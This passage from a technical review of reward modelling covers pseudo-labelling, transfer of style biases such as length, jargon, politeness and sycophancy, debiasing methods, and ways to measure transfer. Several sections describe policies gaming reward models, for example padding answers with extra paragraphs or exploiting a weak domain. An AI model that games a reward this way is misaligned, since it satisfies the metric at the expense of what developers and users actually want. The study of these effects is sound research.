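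| Imitation of the stronger model, no reward model | 70.5 | 66.7 |
| Imitation, then a pseudo-labelled reward model and PPO | 60.9 | 68.5 |
| Imitation, then a pseudo-labelled reward model and GRPO | 68.9 | 65.1 |

Pseudo-labelling helps both methods, but imitation alone explains nearly all of the gain. A policy trained only to copy the stronger model's answers did better on news than either policy that was also trained with a reward model. On cooking, PPO added less than 2 points. GRPO with Llama gave similar results, scoring 80.2% on news against 83.4% for imitation alone. These results are good evidence for using a stronger model's answers as examples, but little evidence about whether pseudo-labelled pairs make a good reward model.

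For safety, too, imitating the stronger model was probably enough, although the gain looks more impressive. When Llama was trained with GRPO, 39.5% of its answers to prompts about violence were safe with a source-trained reward model, compared with 95.6% with a pseudo-labelled one. The OLMo policy that only imitated the stronger model reached 95.6%, and adding GRPO raised this to just 96.0%. Further training on pseudo-labels could also undo the benefit of imitation. When OLMo was trained with DPO after imitating the stronger model, its share of safe answers fell to 63.1%.

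The drawback of pseudo-labels is less varied writing. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each news article and measured diversity as one minus their average similarity in meaning. For Llama trained with DPO, diversity fell from 0.24 with source preferences to 0.07 with pseudo-labels. About 10% of summaries from the policy trained on pseudo-labels followed a stock pattern that began "The article discusses". The stronger model's rate was similar, compared with 0.2% in human summaries.

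Policies trained with a reward model kept more variety. Diversity fell from 0.35 to 0.25 with GRPO and hardly changed with PPO (0.21 to 0.22). Karouzos and colleagues suggest that these policies follow the stronger model's templates less closely because they learn from their own answers. For a developer who wants varied output, this may be a better reason than the win rates to train a reward model.

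The AI judge may also overstate the benefit of pseudo-labelling. In a check of 200 target-domain pairs, it preferred the stronger model's answer to the original more than 96% of the time, so a policy could score well by copying that model's style. On cooking questions, Karouzos and colleagues therefore added a second judge instructed to penalise engineering jargon. Under this judge, the win rate of a Llama policy trained with DPO on engineering preferences fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while the pseudo-labelled policy's rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. Pseudo-labelling seems to have taught the policy something about how cooks answer questions, beyond a generally polished style.

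Pseudo-labelling needs fairly little data. Using only a tenth of the pseudo-labelled news examples lowered the target win rate by 1.4 points with DPO and slightly raised it with three other methods. Karouzos and colleagues did not repeat this test with PPO or GRPO.

They also did not report the accuracy of their reward models. The cooking forum has human votes, so they could have compared three reward models on held-out cooking pairs: one trained on engineering votes, one on pseudo-labels and one on cooking votes. A fourth, trained on the stronger model's comparisons of existing cooking answers, would show whether the stronger model's judgement transfers better than its writing style.

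## Verbosity, politeness and other stylistic biases

A reward model trained on data from another domain can learn that domain's stylistic preferences along with its standards of quality. Length is the most studied example, but preferences for headings, technical vocabulary, confident phrasing and politeness could transfer in the same way.

### How a style feature becomes a shortcut

Suppose labellers in the source domain care only about quality, but better answers there also tend to be longer. A simple reward model scores each answer by

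r = a·q + b·ℓ

Here q is the quality that the model can detect and ℓ is the answer's length in paragraphs. In every training pair, one answer is a paragraph longer than the other. The model can detect which answer is better in 60% of pairs. In the other 40% it can't, perhaps because the answers differ in a fact it hasn't learned, so their scores differ only because of length. If the longer answer is better in 70% of those harder pairs, and a is large enough for quality to determine the ranking in the easier ones, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when b = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

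The length term improves accuracy in the source domain. The model is right on 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 88% of pairs, compared with 80% if it guessed on the harder ones. Suppose that in the target domain the longer answer is better in only 30% of the harder pairs. The model would then be right on 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 72% of pairs, 8 points worse than if it guessed on the harder ones. Testing on held-out source pairs would not reveal the problem, and training on more source data would not fix it, because 0.85 is still the best value for b in the source domain.

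Reinforcement learning can make the damage worse because the training pairs differ by one paragraph, but a policy can add any number. If a detectable advantage in quality adds 3 points to the score, four extra paragraphs outweigh it by adding 3.4.

Labellers who really like long answers would produce the same positive b. In that case the length term is correct in the source domain and wrong only where people want something else. We often can't tell which has happened from the preference pairs alone.

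### What reward models memorise

In July 2026, Verhoeven and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in two datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,396 people in 38 countries, who compared answers from 21 language models. The English part of Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs from people in India and the United States, who compared answers written by a single language model.

They trained a reward model 25 times on each dataset, leaving out a fifth of the users each time. Each pair was therefore in the training data 20 times and held out five times. They then calculated its counterfactual memorisation:

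CM = (average probability given to the chosen answer when the pair was in training) − (the same average when it was held out)

If a model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.90 after training on the pair and 0.35 without it, CM is 0.55. The model had to memorise that pair, because what it learned from the other pairs didn't predict the label. A pair with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93 has a CM of 0.02. A high CM doesn't prove that the model learned a shortcut, since a careless label is also hard to predict and has to be memorised.

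Next, they described each answer with 84 features, such as length, emotion and politeness, and added what the datasets recorded about users and models. They then trained a small network to predict the scores from the differences between answers. The table gives the average size of each group's contribution to the predictions, for the probability on held-out pairs and for CM.

| Feature group | PRISM, held-out | PRISM, CM | Community, held-out | Community, CM |
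|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which language model wrote the answer | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Length and complexity | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal, disclaimers and similar | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Facts about the user | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Politeness | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In PRISM, the identity of the language model that wrote the answer matters most. The reward models rank the 21 language models much as the users do, and do badly on held-out pairs in which a generally unpopular model won. This may partly reflect differences in quality, since popular models probably do write better answers, but the reward models also seem to recognise the language models' writing habits.

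In Community Alignment, having at most a secondary education has the largest effect of any user feature. The reward models predicted these users' held-out choices poorly and had to memorise them. The models were not given users' education levels, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics. However, about nine in ten of them joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues treat the recruitment wave as an artifact of the dataset. But these users may have wanted something different from the majority, in which case a reward model trained mostly on other people would serve them badly.

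The PRISM results on length match the mechanism above. The reward models do well on held-out pairs when the chosen answer is longer and more complex, but have to memorise the exceptions. They also readily predict that people will choose an answer that complies with the request, but have to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal. The evidence on length is less consistent in Community Alignment, where held-out performance tends to be better when the chosen answer has more tokens, but worse when it has more or longer sentences.

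Politeness and sycophancy contribute little in either dataset. The reward models do somewhat better when the chosen answer is more polite, so they may slightly overrate politeness, but length and complexity contribute about seven times as much on held-out pairs in PRISM. The reward models were more often wrong when people chose an answer that accepted the user's framing without question, which is one measure of sycophancy. This suggests that they underrate such answers.

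These small effects don't show that politeness is harmless. Language models nearly always write politely, so the pairs may offer little contrast to learn from. The reward models also had only 1 billion parameters, though a shorter run with 3 billion gave similar results. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained them for three passes through the data, although accuracy was highest after one. Ordinary training would probably lead to less memorisation.

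### Five features in controlled pairs

To measure reliance on style more directly, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, changed one feature of an answer at a time: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. In their jargon example, exercise "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" in the plain answer and promotes "hemodynamic homeostasis" in the jargon-heavy one.

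A language model first rewrote an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Each pair consists of these two rewritten versions, so changes caused by rewriting itself affect both. Each feature had 100 pairs, and three people judged each pair.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's. Skew alone can mislead. If people and a reward model each prefer the more flattering answer half the time, but in different pairs, their skews are equal but the model's miscalibration can be as high as 100%.

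The four reward models tested were all trained on the same Skywork collection, and their preferences differed from people's in 39.4% of pairs on average. For jargon and vagueness, they differed in more than half of pairs, which is worse than chance. They differed least for structure, at 12.6%, because people also liked lists. Language models used as judges also tended to prefer vague answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the reward models' choices was +0.36 across the five features, compared with −0.12 for people's choices. They conclude that reward models amplify small imbalances in the training data.

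The evidence for this link is only suggestive. Lists have the larger imbalance of the two but the lowest miscalibration of all five features. Vagueness has one of the highest miscalibrations, yet its correlation with the training labels was about the same as with people's choices in the controlled pairs. Some of these preferences may already have been present in the underlying language models before any preference training. Training the same language model on a version of the collection without the imbalances would show how much of the preferences comes from the data.

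Research on machine translation gives some evidence that training data contributes to length bias. *Penalizing Length* (2025) studied three sizes of a model that scores translations, all trained on the same data. The average preference for the shorter translation did not shrink with size (51.6%, 53.8% and 54.7%), although the affected languages and the direction of the bias changed. In WorldPM, by contrast, larger models depended less on length.

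How a reward model computes its score also affects how well it transfers. Razin and colleagues trained scalar and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, using the same six language models for both. The implicit models usually did worse than the scalar ones when the test answers were paraphrased or translated, but as well or better when the topic changed to mathematics or code. An implicit model's score comes from the probability of each word, so raising the score of one answer need not raise that of another with the same meaning. A developer who has only an implicit model should therefore test it on reworded answers, even if it does well on a new topic.

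### Three meanings of sycophancy

Studies of sycophancy in reward models seem to disagree, partly because they measure different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues mostly tested flattery and excessive agreement with opinions, such as the view that modern art is lazy. People chose the sycophantic version in about 50% of pairs, the reward models slightly less often, and language models used as judges in about 75 to 85%.

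Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether five reward models would agree with a user's factual mistake. They took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models then agreed with the user in 24 to 63% of cases, compared with 60 to nearly 100% when the user suggested the right answer.

A reward model can thus give no extra credit for compliments but still favor responses that agree with a user's wrong answer. The framing measure in Verhoeven and colleagues' study instead records whether an answer accepts the assumptions behind a request. A developer worried about medical advice would need the factual test most, since agreeing with a patient's wrong self-diagnosis could do more harm than a flattering opening line.

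### Which remedies hold outside the training domain

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with counterexamples. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and left the chosen answer unchanged. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these new pairs and ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by about 4 points for sycophancy and 5 for structure.

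The two-term score would predict this overcorrection. In the new pairs, the feature appears only in rejected answers, so a reward model can rank the pairs correctly by making b negative. That helps with vagueness, which people dislike, but not with lists, which they often want. Adding an equal number of pairs in which the better answer has the feature would remove this new shortcut.

The results provide little evidence on whether the correction transfers. Most of the vagueness questions came from a collection of research questions, so the vagueness correction did carry over to a specialised topic. But language models rewrote both the training and test answers in a similar way, and the reward models may partly have learned to recognise those rewrites.

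Fein and colleagues leave the training data alone and edit the reward model's internal representation. For length, they collected correct solutions to school mathematics problems in concise and verbose versions. The average representation of the verbose solutions minus that of the concise ones, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then remove that direction from every answer's representation h:

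h′ = h − (p·h) p

Suppose h is (3, 4), p is (1, 0), and the scoring layer gives the two components weights of 0.5 and 1. The edit sets the first component to zero, which lowers the score from 5.5 to 4.0. The method needs no retraining.

An older reward model based on DeBERTa scored verbose solutions higher, but several newer ones penalised them and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose right one. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to training data curated against verbosity. A developer who assumes that every reward model favours long answers could therefore add a length penalty to one that already penalises verbosity.

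Fein and colleagues also tested the length direction from mathematics on RewardBench 2, which covers many other kinds of prompt. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, so the correction transferred well. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31. They expected a rise because this model had penalised verbose mathematics solutions. But it already gave longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2, and the mathematics correction strengthened that tendency. This would be harmless only if the longer answers there were better. Average accuracy over the five models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

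When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to chat prompts, Fein and colleagues calculated a new direction from other chat prompts rather than reusing the one from mathematics. This improved the results for four of the five models. The method therefore works across domains, but the direction may need to be estimated again in each. The same approach reduced a bias against answers that express uncertainty. It did not work for sycophancy, where removing the direction for agreeing with the user also reduced agreement with correct suggestions or had other drawbacks.

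Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, add information instead of removing it. Their reward model has one output for the usual score and another for several rated attributes, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. Both outputs share the same underlying language model, and the loss is

L = L_BT + average of ‖predicted ratings − actual ratings‖²

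L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss. Unlike a preference label, the ratings can record that one answer was more verbose and the other more correct, which makes it harder for the model to confuse verbosity with correctness.

Zhang and colleagues tested this outside the training domain. They trained on Skywork's 80,000-pair collection, with HelpSteer2 ratings for answers already in it, which added labels but no text. A policy then answered prompts from a different collection, and a larger reward model trained on that collection scored the answers. In both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, these scores kept rising with the jointly trained model. A method that separates only length from quality did worse, and its policy's scores fell during reinforcement learning. With an imitation loss similar to the one Cheng and colleagues used for their personas, scores rose in reinforcement learning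 but fell in best-of-N selection as N grew.

This is the most relevant of the three tests for a developer who will use the model in a new domain. But the judge was another reward model, which may share some of the same biases, and the main results don't report the length or tone of the answers. So the method may have improved general judgement without reducing any particular style bias. When a 7-billion-parameter model replaced the 2-billion-parameter one, the ordinary reward model showed no clear problem in the new domain either, though joint training still did better.

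### When removing one bias strengthens another

Correcting for one stylistic feature can shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But the policy expressed more confidence (0.84 instead of 0.80), and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and without the penalty the policy was as accurate as before training.

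Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which adds length and which reward models already tend to score lower. The penalty could also increase sycophancy, because sycophantic replies can be shorter. In 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and prompt. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

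They also retested a published method that estimates how scores change with length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. On a set of chat prompts, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy's answers are compared with other answers to the same prompt, and within single prompts, all four newer reward models penalised length after the correction. For three of them, this penalty was stronger than their original bias for or against length. With one reward model, the accuracy of the selected answers to mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

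### Does outside data bring in style biases?

The best evidence that preference data from another domain can make a reward model favor longer answers comes from HelpSteer3-Preference. The model trained only on the dataset's code comparisons relied far more on how elaborate an answer looked than models trained on any one of the other three parts. All of them started from the same language model, and most of the test questions had nothing to do with code. Adding the code comparisons to the other three parts did not have this effect.

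The evidence for compliance is just as direct. Bai and colleagues' models favoured compliance too strongly after training on helpfulness comparisons alone, but much less after training on harmlessness comparisons as well. A bias therefore seems most likely to transfer when a developer trains on a single source and nothing in the data contradicts it.

Data from another domain can also reduce a bias. Zhu and colleagues added code pairs to a general reward model's training data, which seems to have weakened its preference for elaborate answers, most clearly in the smallest version. Other reliable pairs might have done the same. In the WorldPM experiments, models also tended to rely less on length as they trained on more forum votes, but those votes all came from the same source.

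The studies of controlled pairs and internal directions show that finished reward models have biases, but they don't compare the same model trained with and without data from another domain. Verhoeven and colleagues come closer by connecting a model's behavior to features of its training data, which explains how a shortcut could carry over to a new domain. But their held-out users come from the same dataset, so they don't test whether it does.

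Researchers have hardly tested whether a bias towards politeness transfers between domains. Verhoeven and colleagues found a small effect within two chat datasets, and the tests of sycophancy measure flattery or agreement rather than ordinary courtesy. PsyCoPref, the counselling dataset, would suit an experiment because good counselling replies are usually warm. A developer could train one reward model on general pairs and another on the same pairs plus counselling comparisons, then test both on mathematics or medical questions, with every right and wrong answer written in both a neutral and a warm tone. If adding the counselling data lowered accuracy only when the wrong answer was the warmer one, the model would have learned a bias towards warmth from that data.

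## How to measure transfer

Many experiments so far lack a comparison that would show what the outside data contributed, such as a test of the same model without that data. Adding one usually means training a few more models, which costs little compared with collecting expert labels.

### A grid of source and target domains

Suppose a developer has preference pairs for general chat, law and medicine. A sound test of transfer would go as follows:

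1. Set aside test pairs in every domain before any training.
2. Train one reward model on each domain and test every model on every domain. This gives a grid with a row for each source and a column for each target.
3. Add an untrained baseline to each column. A new scoring layer gives meaningless scores, so the baseline can be the original language model, asked to pick the better answer. If training starts from an existing reward model, that reward model is the baseline.
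4. Treat the model trained on the target's own pairs as the ceiling.
5. Give every source the same number of pairs, and start every model from the same language model.
6. Repeat each training run with several random seeds, which change the order of the data and the initial scoring layer.

Only scores in the same column are comparable, because some test sets are harder than others. In the WorldPM study, Wang and colleagues scaled the colours of their grid separately for each column for this reason. Within a column, the three reference points give a simple measure:

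share of the gain recovered = (source-trained − untrained) / (target-trained − untrained)

If the untrained model scores 62%, the target-trained model 82% and the source-trained model 72%, the source data has recovered half of the gain from training on target data. If the untrained model had scored 71%, the source data would have recovered only an eleventh of that gain. Le and colleagues' net transfer score doesn't measure this fraction, because it compares a model with its weak teacher.

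The share is unreliable when training on target data hardly helps. In the Chinese law experiments, Qwen3-8B scored 75.7% when prompted to judge, 73.0% as a scalar model trained on legal pairs, and 78.1% as a scalar model trained on general pairs. The formula gives −0.9, even though the model trained on general pairs scored highest. Reporting all three accuracies alongside the share is safer.

Fixing the starting model matters as much as fixing the amount of data, because someone comparing downloaded reward models could easily mistake the effect of the starting model for the effect of a dataset. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several language models on two preference datasets, Skywork and Tulu. In mathematics, the starting model mattered far more than the dataset, and reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat 70-billion-parameter ones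 built on Llama. With the starting model fixed, Skywork was better for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and Tulu was better for factual accuracy. Combining the two gave the best average for every starting model.

Equal numbers of pairs don't guarantee equally good training. Developers usually train on the data once, but eight of Malik and colleagues' 18 best models were trained on it twice. A developer should therefore tune the number of passes separately for each source, using held-out source pairs to keep the test zero-shot.

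### New prompts, new writers, new criteria

A grid shows how much accuracy drops between domains but not why. The drop could come from unfamiliar prompts or from answers written by unfamiliar language models. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) separates these two causes with four scenarios, in which each is either present or absent.

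| | Answers from the same models as in training | Answers from new models |
|---|---|---|
| **Training prompts** | In-domain | Response-disjoint |
| **New prompts** | Prompt-disjoint | Mutual-disjoint |

The in-domain test uses new answers to the training prompts, written by the same language models. A developer can create all four tests from one dataset by holding back some of the prompts and some of the language models. If accuracy falls mainly in the response-disjoint test, the reward model has probably learned the writing habits of particular models. Adding answers from more models might reduce this problem, but adding more topics would do little.

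Hong and colleagues use a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, so the criteria never change and all four scenarios test only a shift in texts. To measure a shift in criteria, the developer can ask the target domain's labellers to judge a few hundred source pairs again. If they reverse 15% of the labels, and two source labellers would disagree on only 5%, the two domains' criteria differ.

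To improve generalisation, they add a penalty that keeps the scores in each training batch summing to roughly zero, which discourages extreme scores. The penalty improved accuracy in all four scenarios. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, it also led to a policy whose answers on AlpacaEval were 40% shorter and won more often.

### How the test mix changes accuracy

Early in its training, WorldPM was right on 82% of pairs where voters chose the longer answer and 57% of pairs where they chose the shorter one. Suppose a developer tests a model with these accuracies in two domains, one where the chosen answer is longer in 70% of pairs and another where it is longer in 30%.

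First domain: 0.7 × 82 + 0.3 × 57 = 74.5%

Second domain: 0.3 × 82 + 0.7 × 57 = 64.5%

The model is exactly as good at each kind of pair in the second domain as in the first, even though the ten-point drop looks like a failure to transfer. The mix of pairs can also change which of two models looks better. A model that is right on 70% of both kinds would score lower than this one in the first domain and higher in the second.

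The simplest remedy is to report the two groups separately, or to average them with equal weight, which gives 69.5% in both domains. Another is to balance the test set in advance, as LitBench does. The balanced figure is better for finding out what a model has learned, but 74.5% is the right forecast for a developer whose users prefer the longer answer 70% of the time.

### Style control by regression

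Splitting the pairs into groups becomes impractical with several style features at once. For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues used a regression instead, adapting a method from Chatbot Arena. Let D be the reward model's score for answer A minus its score for answer B. For each style feature s, they calculate a relative difference and then normalise it:

Z = (s(A) − s(B)) / (s(A) + s(B))

The four features are length in tokens and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. A weighted sum then replaces the original difference in scores:

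R = αD + β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂ + β₃Z₃ + β₄Z₄

The predicted probability that people prefer A is σ(R). The regression fits α and the four β values to the test labels, using the same loss as Bradley-Terry training.

Suppose A has 300 tokens and B has 100, so Z for length is 0.5 before normalising. The reward model scores A 0.3 lower than B. With α = 1, a length weight of 0.8 and no other differences in style, R is −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1. The predicted chance that people prefer A rises from 43% to 52%.

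The method leaves the labellers' preference for long answers in place but gives every reward model the length correction that best fits the test set, so no model wins just because its length bias happens to match theirs. A reward model that had learned only to count tokens would gain almost nothing over having no reward model.

This becomes a problem when style is part of quality. Cooks may prefer recipes with numbered steps because they are easier to follow. A reward model that has learned this loses its advantage over one that ignores numbering, because the regression adds whatever preference for numbered steps each model is missing. It would keep some advantage if it had also learned when numbering doesn't help, since each β is the same for every prompt.

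Style control can also hide the harm from outside data that a developer is trying to measure. If that data has trained a reward model to overrate long answers, the regression uses target labels to correct the error, but a zero-shot user doesn't have those labels. Raw accuracy shows how well the model would perform in use, while controlled accuracy shows how well it ranks answers after adjusting for the four style features. A large gap between the two suggests that style is causing much of the loss. The regression doesn't correct for features it doesn't measure, such as warmth or jargon, and it can fit noise on a small test set unless the developer estimates the weights on separate pairs.

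### Sampling error

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent test pairs is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

JudgeBench's coding section has only 42 pairs. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 / 42), or 7.7 points. A 95% interval extends about 15 points either way, so a model that scores 60% could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 45% to 75%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing.

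When two models are tested on the same pairs, the most informative pairs are those that only one model gets right. The best and worst of NVIDIA's nine scalar reward models differ by seven correct answers on the 42 test pairs. If the better model alone was right on 12 pairs and the worse one alone on five, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 14% of the time. If the better model alone was right on seven pairs and the worse one alone on none, the chance would be under 2%. Published tables give only the totals, so readers can't tell these cases apart.

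At 75% accuracy, a standard error of 2 percentage points requires about 470 test pairs, and 1 point requires about 1,900. Several pairs built from one prompt give less information than the same number of pairs from separate prompts, because a model that gets one pair wrong may get the others wrong for the same reason. Extra random seeds average out variation between training runs, but they don't reduce the error from a small test set.

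### Artefacts in RewardBench

A large test set can still mislead if the chosen and rejected answers differ in some irrelevant way. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA point out that in RewardBench's mathematics section, the chosen solutions put the final answer in a box, while the rejected ones put it after a heading. A rule could score very well by checking only for the box. Training data from another domain would then seem to transfer well if its chosen answers also used boxes. RewardBench also favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements, because GPT-4 labelled some of the hard chat pairs.

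Running a few crude rules on the test set is a quick way to check whether something as simple as answer length could explain a good score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), includes a "naive verbosity" model that scores between 48% and 52% on four of the five tests of correctness but only 31% on programming. If it simply prefers the longer answer, as its name suggests, a rule that prefers the shorter answer would score about 69% on programming, better than most of the reward models tested in the paper. Preference data from another domain could therefore seem to transfer well to code just because it happened to teach brevity.

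Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 partly to avoid such problems. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. The six sections cover factual accuracy, following exact instructions (such as avoiding the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench, though part of that drop comes from having to pick one answer out of four.

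The ties section tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally correct answers, which pairwise accuracy does not measure. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a reward model should not strongly prefer red to green. The section's score depends partly on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If red scores 2.0, green 1.5 and a wrong answer 0.2, the gap is 1.3 and the spread is 0.5, so the model passes this check.

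The sections range from 102 to 495 prompts but count equally in the average. In the section with exact instructions, which has 160 prompts, a score near 50% has a standard error of 4 points, so small differences between models there mean little.

### One set of answers, several criteria

*RMGAP*, a benchmark from May 2026, gives a reward model no advantage for always preferring the same style. Zhou and Li had language models write four answers to the same question, varying formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model then wrote a new prompt that made that answer the most suitable of the four. For a question about armed robbery, the new prompts included requests for a precise legal definition and for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop.

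Each answer is correct for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A reward model that always ranked the four answers in the same order would be right on 25% of the prompts and 50% of the pairs, whatever the order, so a model has to use the prompt to do better.

The best of the 24 models tested picked the right answer 49.27% of the time. The highest pairwise accuracy was 69.97%, but picking the right answer requires scoring it above three others. If these comparisons were independent, a model with a 70% chance of getting each one right would get all three right only 34% of the time. The real figure is higher because a model that gets one comparison right on a prompt is more likely to get the others right too.

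Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of every prompt and checked whether the ranking stayed the same. This check is useful in any transfer test, since a model whose ranking changes when a request is reworded has probably not learned the criterion. But RMGAP's prompts state the desired style, so a good score would not show that a reward model can apply an unstated criterion, such as putting safety before warmth in medical advice.

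*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on user preferences they aren't given. Each chosen answer satisfies criteria drawn from one user's history, and the rejected answer is written to avoid them. The best model reached 75.94% accuracy in its strongest domain without any information about the user, partly because the rejected answers were slightly worse in general. Human checkers rated them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 or more for the chosen answers. A clean test of personal criteria would need pairs that score equally on everything else.

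### Best-of-N selection as a test

Pairwise accuracy matters only if it leads to better answers. Best-of-N selection tests this without training a policy. Each reward model picks from the same set of answers, for example 16, to each prompt in the target domain, and experts or a program judge the picks. Random choice is the baseline, and the best available answer is the ceiling. If 40% of all answers are correct and 85% of prompts have at least one correct answer, a reward model can improve on random choice by at most 45 percentage points. One that picks a correct answer for 60% of prompts has gained 20 of those 45 points.

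Benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers on seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction-following. A model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with its average result. Scores on the benchmark's mathematics section predicted results in mathematics and code especially well. Liu and colleagues found that reward models with higher RM-Bench scores produced larger best-of-N gains in both fields.

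Testing a reward model at several values of N, the number of answers it chooses from, shows whether it still chooses well as N grows. A larger set of answers is more likely to include a correct one, but also more likely to include one that exploits a flaw in the reward model. Frick and colleagues plot the quality of the chosen answer for every N from 1 to 32. On programming problems, the curves for many reward models rose and then fell. A reward model trained with data from another domain may match one trained without it at N = 4 and do much worse at N = 32, so a transfer test should include both values.

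### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the policy changes in response to the scores. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Most reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised that average to about 60. A low benchmark score was a sign that training might go poorly, but above a modest level, higher scores brought little further improvement in the policy.

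Some high-scoring reward models did much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, or when the reward model had been trained only on Skywork's pairs while the policy was trained on prompts from the Tulu collection. The second case is a failure of transfer that the benchmark score did not reflect. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own policy's base model rather than simply download the top-ranked reward model.

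Frick and colleagues used human judges. Nine reward models each ranked 16 answers to 8,000 prompts, and the team trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of rankings with DPO. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies and three unmodified models. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from, including the one trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters).

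Accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes was the best predictor of these results, with a correlation of 0.77, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. But with nine models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues identified this measure as the best after comparing many. The RewardBench result also needs caution because they picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, which leaves little variation for its scores to explain.

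A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the policy's ranking better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The suggested explanation is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. If that is right, a developer adding outside data should first check the domain where the reward model is least accurate.

Newer studies find weaker links between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies with 13 reward models each, running each combination three times, and used another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The correlation between the two stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The team had chosen reward models with widely differing RewardBench 2 scores, so a narrow range of models can't explain the weak correlation.

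Their explanation is that some errors do no harm. In a simplified model of training, the log-weight of an answer y (the number that determines its probability) changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its score and V the policy's average score. If the policy's answers average 2.0 and the reward model wrongly scores a bad answer 1.0 and a better one 0.5, training tends to make both less likely. The wrong order hardly matters. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes matter little either.

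An error in the reward model can even help training. Suppose an excellent answer scores 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and has a probability of 30%, and everything else scores −1. The average score is −0.44. The rate, which is an answer's probability times its score's margin over the average, is 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent one. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre answer first and may stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the policy would move straight towards the excellent one.

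Shang and colleagues therefore propose a version of accuracy that does not count a wrong ranking as an error when all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was often still weak. The measure also depends on the policy, so a reward model that suits one policy can be poor for another.

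A generative reward model's written reasons may be more informative than its verdicts. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two such models with almost identical accuracy (74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 65.1% and 65.2% on PPE's human votes). The policy trained with the first model collapsed, while the one trained with the second kept improving. On HelpSteer3, the first model's reasons didn't match the reference explanation in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the second.

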